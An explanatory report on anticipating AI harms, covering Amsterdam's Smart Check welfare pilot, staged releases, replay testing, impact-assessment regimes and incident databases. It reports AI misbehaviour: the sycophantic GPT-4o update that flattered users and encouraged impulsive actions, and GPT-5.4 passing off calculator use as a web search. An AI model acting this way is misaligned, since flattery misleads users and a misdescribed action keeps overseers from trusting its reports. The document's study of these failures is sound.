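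Another problem was that more than half of the past investigations in the training data carried the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they screened. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation and 7 percent of new applications do. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44. Adjusted for the new base rate, the odds are (56/44) × (7/93), or about 0.096, which is a probability of about 9 percent.

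The actual mismatch was smaller, because the pilot's flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. But the mismatch probably helps explain why the model flagged too many people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

Some of that reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men. Women would be wrongly flagged 22 percent more often, but a fair model would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The published accounts don't give the real counts for women and men. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and he wanted another 12 months to test it.

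The sources also disagree about whether the pilot had a comparison group. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, a person also reviewed each application, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city couldn't tell whether the results had changed because of the model or because different people had applied that summer. It could have avoided this problem by randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers.

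### A safeguard or a mistake

Smart Check's defenders can argue that the pilot worked. The city tried the model on a limited number of people, checked it for bias, and stopped when the results were bad. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which is small compared with the damage from the national scandal. Without a live trial, the city might have relied on the good results from 2022 and used a faulty model on every future applicant.

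Critics think the project should have ended long before then. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said it had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on a fundamentally bad idea. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. The elected city council learned about the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. By then officials had worked on the model for years, which made it harder to discuss whether the city should score applicants at all.

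The pilot was a good way to test whether the model worked, but it couldn't resolve the Participation Council's objection, because even an accurate and unbiased model would have scored every applicant to find a small number of fraudulent claims. The city should have made a public decision on that objection in 2022, before it spent more money and exposed anyone to an investigation. It could also have done a second shadow run with the reweighted model and new applications, which might have revealed the reversed bias without any consequences for applicants.

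Cancelling the project did not give applicants a fair process either. They went back to caseworkers who, according to the city's test, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The model had shown the same bias in the pilot. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

### Staged release and the GPT-4o update

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a small share of its users and widens access only if the results are acceptable. The stages are of little use unless the developer decides beforehand what to measure, which result would make it stop, and how it would return to the old system. Early stages also miss many harms because they include few people. If each befriending client has a 1 percent chance of a particular harm, the chance that at least one client is harmed is 33 percent in a first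 group of 40, 78 percent among 150, and 98 percent among all 400.

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that a developer can run several kinds of trial and still release a harmful change. The new version flattered ChatGPT's users, and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept the model from being too agreeable.

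Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, checked its safety, and had experienced staff talk to it. It also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one and compares the results. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for excessive agreement and decided to trust the users' response.

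The A/B test was a poor check for excessive agreement because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, then judged it partly by the same kind of approval. If people enjoy agreement, a model that agrees too much will do well in both training and testing. The testers' unease was vague, but it didn't depend on those ratings, so it should have counted for more.

OpenAI expanded the update from a small test to full release in two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Baltimore's schools could not have withdrawn their gun-detection system nearly as fast. But a rollback doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed. If someone had been looking for the right problem, a slower rollout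 would have exposed fewer people to it.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for excessive agreement, give more weight to expert testers' assessments, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another check, which OpenAI had added by June 2026. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of known kinds. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations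 to see how well the simulation predicted the model's behaviour.

Using messages from real people, with their moods and spelling, avoids one weakness of simulated users. In tests on about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of misbehaviour typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. For example, if a model misbehaved in 10 of every 100,000 messages, the prediction might have been 15.

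In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by at least half between one model and the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had previously caused trouble. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before.

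Williams and colleagues also made some large errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They had predicted that this would happen 1.7 times in every 100,000 replies, but it happened 35.2 times, about 21 times as often. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, and engineers may be able to fix these differences.

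Replays might have caught the GPT-4o problem, because a grader could have counted replies that agreed too readily. But replays use past conversations, and people may talk to a new model differently. Replays also test only one reply at a time. If a model supports a user's suspicions about her sister, each reply may sound kind, but months of such replies could end the sisters' relationship.

### Slow, rare and shared harms

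A pilot can only detect harms that appear before it ends. The Smart Check pilot lasted a few months, long enough to count wrongful flags but too short to see whether people put through a needless investigation would avoid applying again years later. A three-month trial of the companion chatbot could show that clients like it, but probably not that volunteers will gradually leave over two years.

Detecting rare harms takes many cases as well as time. If a harm affects none of 1,600 applicants, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 530. (When nothing happens in *n* cases, the upper limit with 95 percent confidence is roughly 3/*n*.) At that rate, about 65 of the 35,000 people on welfare in Amsterdam at the end of 2024 would be harmed. OpenAI's replays cover far more cases, but the company says the replays can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a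 service that handles 100 million messages a day could produce 500 failures daily.

Harms that people share are hard to detect even in a large pilot. If five members of the lunch club join the pilot and stop coming, the club survives, and the pilot shows no harm to it. After a full release, two more may leave, enough to close the club. If the club closes during the pilot, members without the app lose it too, so comparing clients who have the app with those who don't would show no difference.

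One remedy is to introduce a system to whole communities and compare them with others. The council could offer the app in only some neighbourhoods, then count how many clubs close with and without it. But this leaves far fewer units to compare, so chance has a larger effect. The vaccination trial in Ghana assigned interventions to whole villages, and the sample that Batistoni's group used as a pilot had only ten or eleven villages per intervention. The larger cash payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in that sample but to raise it by 11.2 points in a larger group of other villages, and even the second estimate was uncertain.

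Simulations can suggest which interactions to watch, but they can't replace these expensive comparisons, because evidence about the size of those interactions still has to come from real communities. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 language models on nine laboratory experiments and found that the models had more trouble reproducing experiments in which several people interacted than those with a single decision-maker. Zhu's results for groups are more encouraging, but they come from a foreign-policy exercise, which is much simpler than a town.

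Monitoring after release can detect some harms that develop slowly, as long as there are still people who don't use the system to compare with those who do. The council could randomly choose 100 clients to keep their weekly calls from volunteers for two years, offer the app to the others, and ask both groups every few months whom they have seen. This would also keep some volunteers in practice in case the council later had to withdraw the app.

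## Impact assessments: how findings reach a decision

An impact assessment is a documented procedure for using findings about a system's effects to reach a decision. The organisation identifies the system's likely effects, rates them and records what it will do about them. A pilot may show that a model wrongly flags too many people, or a claimant may explain how a missed payment affects her. Such findings protect people only if someone with authority changes the system or decides not to use it.

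### From a finding to a duty

At the benefits office, the assessment would begin with scoping, in which the office writes down which decisions the model influences, whom they affect and which of those people's rights and interests are at stake. Most of this can come from a context analysis, but checking a list of legal rights can reveal effects that don't appear in a description of the product. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, gives the example of companion robots in education. The values a robot suggests to children may affect their freedom of thought and religion as well as their schooling.

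The European Commission's research department issued Mantelero's note in May 2026 for researchers seeking EU funding. The note carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance, although its method is meant to fit the EU's AI Act. Researchers plan and scope the assessment, identify and analyse the risks, then decide how to manage them. They fill in one questionnaire, and their project's reviewers fill in another.

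An assessor usually rates a risk by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose the benefits office flags 500 claimants a year, suspends all their payments and later finds that 200 of them were eligible. If one suspension in five begins in the week before rent is due, about 40 eligible people a year will be short of rent. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. The office can refund a late fee but can't restore a lost home, so it should rate eviction as severe even if only one of the 40 is evicted.

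The office then has to turn each serious risk into an instruction. For example, an entry could state that from launch, the software will block any suspension in the ten days before rent is due, and the head of benefits will check the log every month. This is more useful than "Staff should take care with suspensions", which gives nobody a specific task. The entry would also state what happens if these measures fail, such as that the office will switch the model off if more than five eligible claimants in a year still miss a rent payment.

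A named person then has to accept the remaining risk or refuse to. This should be someone who can refuse without harming their own position, which usually rules out the project manager. After sign-off, the office publishes the assessment and specifies the dates and events that will reopen it. But an official can read about a severe risk, sign the form and launch the system anyway. The office can make this harder by writing down, before it knows the ratings, which results would stop the project.

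### How Canada calculates a score

Canada's federal government has turned much of this procedure into a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments must complete it for any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. The current version, dated May 2026 and described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and a maximum of 126 points.

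If the benefits office were a Canadian federal department, its risk score might look like this (the office's points are invented):

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, including the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 31 |
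| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 94 |

The office divides 94 by 169 and gets 55.6 percent, which puts the model at Level III (high). Scores of up to 25 percent are Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 percent is Level III, and above 75 percent is Level IV (very high).

Answers to the mitigation questions can lower the impact level. The questions cover consultations, data quality, privacy, and procedural fairness, such as whether claimants can challenge a decision. If the office earns at least 80 percent of the 77 mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from its raw score. With 61 points, the model stays at Level III, but with 62, its score drops to 79.9, or 47.3 percent, and it moves to Level II. The deduction would move any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II.

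The level matters because it decides what the department must do next. The 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these requirements, among others:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert, or a journal article | One expert, or a journal article | Two experts, or a journal article |
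| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | A person makes it | A person makes it |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

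According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, a June 2025 revision strengthened the directive's rules on transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. The type of peer review and the amount of human involvement still depend on the impact level in the current tool. Under the 2023 rules, that one extra mitigation point would have let the office suspend payments automatically without the deputy head's approval.

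A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. It publishes the second version on a government website and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The department can lower a system's level only through a new assessment, not by carrying out the peer review and other measures that the level triggers.

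### What the arithmetic rewards

The deduction is sensibly limited, so a department can't make a dangerous system look harmless by promising many safeguards. A system with a raw score of 70 percent, for example, stays at Level III however many safeguards the department lists. The questionnaire also gives a team new to such assessments a definite place to start.

However, when the points are added up, a severe effect on people counts for little on its own. The data questions carry slightly more points than all the questions about impact. A system with the maximum 52 points for impact and none for anything else would score only 31 percent, which is Level II. No real system would get this result, because one that can ruin people's lives will also score in other areas.

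Consultation also carries little weight. Its four questions are worth ten points, up from two in the earlier version. A department that earned all 67 other mitigation points would have 87 percent of the total and qualify for the deduction without consulting anyone. Other rules require it to consult its lawyers but may not require it to consult its clients.

More worrying, a team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. Suppose the benefits office bought its model and can't find out how the supplier collected the data. If the missing answers would have added ten of its 94 points, its score falls to 84, or 49.7 percent, and the model drops to Level II. The second assessment may correct this,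 but only if the supplier has answered by then. Giving unknown risks the highest score would be safer, and would also give the office a reason to keep asking.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of "high-risk" AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The EU has no points system for these assessments. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It covers high-risk uses in fields such as education, employment, policing, asylum and public benefits, but not critical infrastructure.

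The assessment has six parts:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own processes
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which kinds of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if a harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain.

For the benefits office, the last part would include a way for a claimant to get her payments restored before rent is due. The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. In similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the developer (the "provider" in the Act). It must update the assessment if anything in it changes.

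Deployers don't have to do any of this yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duty to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. For systems already on the market or in use on that date, the high-risk rules apply only if their design later changes significantly. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that launched its model in November 2027 could run it for two years and nine months before the law required an assessment.

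Many deployers already have to complete a data protection assessment, which covers how they handle personal data. The rights assessment previously had to "complement" that assessment. The 2026 changes also let a deployer refer to the relevant parts of it or copy them in. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the rights assessment but warns that deployers could use this option as a shortcut and narrow the rights assessment to data protection. This could happen at the benefits office, whose data protection assessment would cover who can read claimants' bank statements but probably not when their payments stop. However, the change saves the office from describing the same database twice, and the law allows cross-references only for duties already met in the data protection assessment.

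A bigger gap is that many systems will never need a rights assessment. The council's companion chatbot doesn't decide who gets a service, so it probably isn't high-risk under the Act, even if it harms the lunch club. A developer can also decide that a system used in a high-risk field poses no significant risk because, for example, it only does a preparatory task. The deployer then has no duty to look for harms under Article 27, so that duty depends on the developer's judgement of its own product.

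*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives reasons to doubt such judgements. People FRA interviewed who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. FRA also describes software that analyses asylum seekers' speech to help determine where they come from. A developer might call this a preparatory task, but if the software makes a mistake and officials don't correct it, someone could lose the right to asylum. Developers usually have to register such exemptions in an EU database, which should help regulators detect abuse. However, the public will see less about exemptions in policing, migration and asylum.

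### HUDERIA and US federal rules

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI that requires countries to assess and reduce risks. In November 2024, as FRA notes, its AI committee adopted a method for doing this, called HUDERIA. The method is non-binding, so countries that join the treaty can use another. Assessors analyse the system's context to decide whether the system needs a closer look, engage the people it may affect, rate the possible harms by how serious, widespread, reversible and likely they are, and write a plan to reduce them. HUDERIA has a separate stage for engaging stakeholders, whereas the text of Article 27 doesn't require deployers to consult anyone.

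US federal agencies follow a memorandum, M-25-21, that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using one, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and an official accepts the risk in writing. Agencies had a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work.

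The American rules apply to federal agencies, so a school district such as Baltimore County's can buy a gun detection system without following them. The federal reviewer is also a colleague of the people who want the system, and so is less independent than an outside reviewer.

### What completed assessments show

There is very little evidence about whether these assessments prevent harm. Canada has required them since 2019 and should have the best public record, but even the number completed there is hard to establish. An article in The Conversation, written while the federal government's proposed AI law was still under debate, counted only 18 published assessments. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes that departments are meant to put their assessments on the open government portal, "and some are" there. She suggests that the new register link to them.

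That register, which the government published in November 2025, lists more than 400 AI systems at over 40 institutions, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). Many of these systems don't make or support decisions about clients, so they don't need an assessment. Dividing the number of published assessments by 400 therefore wouldn't give the compliance rate. Calculating it requires knowing how many of the systems need an assessment.

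Even a reliable count would not show how good the assessments are. The Treasury Board team that oversees the questionnaire calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Published results can be brief about the safeguards. For example, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for software that helps officers manage a workload of claims, the department gave itself 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. This put the software at Level I, with no peer review or public notice. If the department used the version of the form with a maximum of 126, as seems likely, three more points would have made it Level II and brought in an outside reviewer. The rating may well be right, but readers have only the department's own answers to judge it by.

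European evidence comes from before the new duty applies. FRA interviewed 38 developers, deployers and experts in five countries between summer 2024 and early 2025. None of the developers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They looked mainly at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. Nobody working on education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

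FRA's sample was small, and many of the interviewees were waiting for official guidance. At the end of 2025, the EU's AI Office was still preparing the template that deployers will have to fill in. The template's questions will matter a great deal if deployers don't think of these rights themselves. A template could at least stop a police force from overlooking the presumption of innocence, but it can't make up for the lack of evidence about which protective measures work. FRA found few that had been shown to be effective, and interviewees relied heavily on having a person check the system's output, even though people often defer to a computer.

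None of this evidence includes a project that an assessment stopped, but that doesn't prove assessments never stop one. Canadian departments publish the final version of an assessment shortly before a system goes into use, so the public may never hear about the most successful assessments, those that persuade a department to drop an idea early. It is also possible that assessments fail to stop projects, as in Amsterdam, where a welfare model passed several official reviews and the city stopped it only after a live pilot. Governments could settle the question with little effort by publishing a short notice, with the reason, whenever a department abandons or substantially changes a project after an assessment.

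### Who does the assessing

The organisation that carries out an assessment usually wants the system. A developer wants to sell it, and a benefits office may already have counted the expected savings in next year's budget. Kieslich and colleagues cite the concern that companies will concentrate on the risks that disrupt their business least. Even an honest official with 61 mitigation points can reread an ambiguous question, give herself the benefit of the doubt and avoid months of extra work.

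Outside review is the obvious remedy, and Canada requires some at Level II and above. But under the 2023 rules, the department picks the reviewer, who can be a contractor it pays. Reviewers who want more work from the department therefore have a reason to go easy on it. The department may also publish a plain-language summary instead of the whole review. The government could avoid the conflict of interest by having a central office assign reviewers and pay them the same whatever they conclude. FRA argues that self-assessment works only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise. Some of the data protection authorities that will take on new duties under the AI Act already struggle with their current work.

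A form also influences which effects count as impacts. Kieslich and colleagues point out that some harms are much easier to measure than others, and that even a numerical rating of a human rights risk depends on the judgement of whoever gives it. The benefits office can count how many days late a payment is, but it would struggle to quantify the humiliation of a claimant it wrongly suspects of fraud, even though she might consider that the worst part. Kieslich's group wants stories from affected people to supplement the ratings, and acknowledges that companies and standards bodies prefer fixed metrics. A department could use metrics to compare hundreds of systems and still print claimants' accounts in full beside the scores.

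The people described in an assessment can seldom set its scope, see a draft or reject the result. Publication helps, because a tenants' union can compare the benefits office's answers with its members' experience. But in Canada the public version comes out when the system is nearly ready, and under the EU's rules the full results may stay unpublished. The office could publish its first draft before it signs a contract, and let claimants' representatives attach their objections to the final version that the official has to sign.

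Findings also tend to arrive too late. Article 27 requires an assessment before first use, but by then a deployer may have paid for the system, moved staff to other work and announced the launch. An assessor who finds a serious problem at that point is asking her employer to write off the money. Canada's design-phase assessment comes earlier, but a department has normally decided by then to automate something. The benefits office can protect itself by doing a short assessment before it invites bids and by including a contract clause that lets it withdraw without penalty if the full assessment finds a serious problem. Suppliers will charge more for such a clause, but the extra charge will probably be much less than the cost of a failed system.

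### Developers, deployers and liability

A deployer's assessment depends on the information the developer provides. Under Article 27, the benefits office must consider that information when it describes the risks, and follow the developer's instructions when it arranges human oversight. If the developer doesn't mention that the model calculates each score only once, the office may assume that new evidence updates the score, and its assessment will contain the same mistake.

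*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. Deployers often have less power and money, and may not be best placed to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Its September report calls for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties.

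The committee is right that a small council can't negotiate on equal terms with a global software company or inspect a model that the company keeps secret. But the committee's own principle would sometimes make the deployer responsible. Omnilert could have made a cancelled alert impossible to miss, but only the school district could decide whether principals needed to receive alerts. At the benefits office, the developer is responsible for a model that performs badly for claimants with irregular wages, and the office is responsible for suspending payments the day before rent is due. Both are responsible for some failures, such as when a screen hides how old a score is and caseworkers haven't been trained to ask.

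The EU's 2026 amendments divide the duties more precisely in the common case where a company or public body turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general assistant to rank benefit claims. That organization takes on the legal duties of a developer. The original developer must help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. Countries can fine developers that refuse.

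However, these duties don't apply if the original developer has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A large company could put this prohibition in its standard terms, and a council that ignored it would take on all the duties without any right to the information. The exception is fair to a developer that never wanted benefits offices to use its product, but it is much harder to defend if its sales staff are offering them the product. A regulator could reasonably refuse to apply the exception in that case.

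Liability gives developers a reason to look for harms, but it can also discourage them from writing down what they find, because a claimant's lawyer may use the document in court. A law can reduce this by making developers worse off with no assessment than with one that describes a risk candidly. For example, a court could presume that a developer knew about any failure that a competent assessment would have found, and treat a documented risk more leniently if the developer warned its customers and tried to fix the problem. The benefits office would then be more likely to hear about the ageing scores before it suspended anyone's rent money.

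## What anticipation catches and what it misses

Scenario reviews, consultations and impact assessments all produce lists of possible harms. Hardly anyone has tested such a list for AI by checking it against what later went wrong. The nearest substitute is a comparison of the risks that developers document, the risks that researchers write about, and the incidents that reach the news.

### Warnings compared with incidents

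*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) began with 461,181 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models on the website Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those still contained the template's placeholder text. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,672 cards with unique risk sections. They used GPT-4o to extract the risks from these cards, then merged similar ones into a catalog of 2,863 risks.

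They then compared developers' warnings with 967 risks that the MIT Risk Repository had collected from 43 research frameworks, and with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | About 40%, together with the next row | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
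| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly warn about problems they can see while testing a model, such as biased or wrong answers. Bias and system failures make up 81 percent of their warnings and 51 percent of incidents. Many of the other incidents are frauds and deepfakes intended to do damage. Excluding malicious use, bias and system failures account for about 65 percent of incidents (51 of the remaining 78 points), so developers' main concerns are reasonable. But they write very little about what happens to people who rely on a system too much.

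Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they measure how much attention a subject gets, not whether anyone predicted a particular harm. A model card with the warning that a model "makes mistakes" adds to the developers' total for system failures, although nobody could act on it. They also did not check whether the models involved in incidents had cards that warned of them. Some incidents involved quite different technology, such as a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray.

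Copied warnings also complicate the comparison. Rao's team counted all 37,401 mentions of risk on the cards, including copies, reasoning that the other collections also contain repeats. But the AI Incident Database groups news reports about the same event, while a popular model's warning can appear on hundreds of cards whose developers never thought about the risk. The paper reports the same shares, 44 and 37 percent, for the catalog's unique risks, so copying may not have affected the two largest categories much.

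Shares can also mislead because they have to add up to 100 percent. If two of the 100 incidents in a database involve overreliance, their share is 2 percent. Adding 100 reports of deepfake scams lowers that share to 1 percent, even though overreliance has hurt just as many people as before.

### Harms that never become incidents

Incident databases rely mainly on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things that a raw count can't separate:

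recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms reported

Suppose an app makes 10,000 of its 10 million users seriously dependent on it, and newspapers report two of those cases. Suppose also that a faulty machine injures 40 people, and newspapers report 30 of those cases. The database would show 15 times as many injuries as cases of dependence, even though dependence was 250 times as common.

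Even the cases already in a database are hard to count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But three of the 2025 entries covered many people, and one of those three was based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The estimated number of cases, as opposed to entries, rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and part of that increase must come from OpenAI publishing a number.

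A harm that is rare in these records may therefore be common but unreported. It may also happen too gradually to be recorded. A call centre that stops replacing staff who leave can lose half its jobs without any event a journalist would call an incident. Or most of the harm may not have happened yet, because few people use the system so far.

Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18 percent of the risks researchers list, compared with 4 percent of incidents. Rao and colleagues call this emphasis forward-looking. They may be right, but incident data can't show whether a warning is early or mistaken, and anyone whose prediction fails can say the harm is just slow to appear. Researchers should therefore say where else the harm would show up and by when. For example, job losses should appear in employment statistics, and electricity use in utilities' figures.

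Mengesha's group recommends estimating exposure and harm separately, then asking whether harm per use is rising or falling. If the plausible estimates for either differ more than 100-fold, analysts should decline to answer. Better reporting would help, but the EU AI Act doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the serious incident reports they receive.

Records can also misstate the cause of an incident. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, including the police stop at Kenwood High School. They classified the stop mainly as a reliability failure and listed "no human confirmation step before an armed response" as a contributing cause. But human reviewers had already cancelled the alert. A team relying on this description might add another reviewer without fixing the misleading phone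 message.

### Unforeseen, overruled or unmeasured

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read 499 reported incidents and identified 41 kinds of harm. Only one kind was missing from the earlier research they had reviewed, which gives some reason to doubt organisations when they say, as they often do after an accident, that nobody could have seen it coming. The missing harm was AI-written material overwhelming a place meant for human work. Several magazines, for instance, closed their online submission pages because editors couldn't keep up. Li's team attributed only six incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use.

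Both figures probably overstate how well foresight works. Li and colleagues began with existing lists of harms, so they were likely to fit new cases into old categories. They also worked from public reports, which seldom reveal what a developer had considered. And a warning in a research paper doesn't help a product team that hasn't read it. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which over half of machine-learning practitioners said they had found serious problems only after deploying a system.

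Still, some failures are hard to call surprising because similar ones had happened before. Feffer and colleagues list several examples. A Google system tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and a Meta system labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. Microsoft's chatbot learned to repeat hate speech in 2016, and in 2020 a chatbot from the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab used offensive language with gay and disabled people. Feffer and colleagues blame practitioners' ignorance of past cases. That may be true of a small start-up, but Meta's engineers had probably heard about Google's error. They may have lacked a good test for the problem, or a manager may have judged the risk acceptable.

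These explanations call for different remedies. If nobody foresaw the harm, the organisation needs to consult more people or look at more past cases. If someone foresaw it and a manager overruled them, as Amsterdam's officials overruled the Participation Council, another workshop would only produce more ignored warnings. The objector needs the power to delay the project, or at least to get an answer from someone outside it. If people foresaw the harm but nobody measured it, the organisation needs a test for it, with a result that would stop the launch. OpenAI had no such test for excessive agreement when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

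Real cases can involve more than one of these failures. A manager who refuses to pay for a test has overruled the person who asked for it and also left the harm unmeasured. An investigator needs dated records of who raised a concern, who answered it and what anyone tested. One email that predicted the disaster isn't enough, because a large project may produce hundreds of warnings, and most of the harms they predict never happen. A fair investigation would also count the similar warnings that proved wrong.

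### Companion chatbots and children

The case of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, shows how hard it is to assign responsibility without such records. A fourteen-year-old boy formed a close relationship with one of its chatbots over several months and died by suicide in 2024. Other families have also sued over the deaths of children who used chatbots. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the lawsuits allege that the products lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to users' mental health problems.

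People had warned about parts of this danger for years. In 2021, a DeepMind taxonomy of language-model risks included the harm that can result when people treat a model as human. In guidance published the same year, UNICEF asked for AI policies to reflect children's stage of development and their dependence on others. Italy's data protection authority gave a more specific warning in February 2023, when it ordered the maker of Replika, another companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of age checks. In the incident records, the American Psychological Association's warning about chatbots on Character.AI itself is listed under 2025, after the boy's death.

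Some people had therefore anticipated this kind of harm, but the public record doesn't establish whether people at Character.AI had foreseen it, whether anyone overruled them, or what the company had tested. Jiao and colleagues classify the main failure as overreliance or a misleadingly human design. They also note that the chatbot didn't direct the boy to crisis support when he mentioned self-harm, and that a child could use it for emotionally intimate conversations. They take these details from news coverage and don't claim to know what caused his death.

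The most useful point from Jiao's group for a developer is that a child's conversations with the app could end in harm even if no single reply broke a safety rule. OpenAI's replays would also miss this kind of harm. To catch it, the developer would have to follow the whole relationship, checking whether the child talks to the app for longer each week, gives up other activities, or mentions self-harm repeatedly without an adult finding out. The group recommends evaluating whole sessions, letting guardians see more, and requiring the app to involve a person when a child is in danger.

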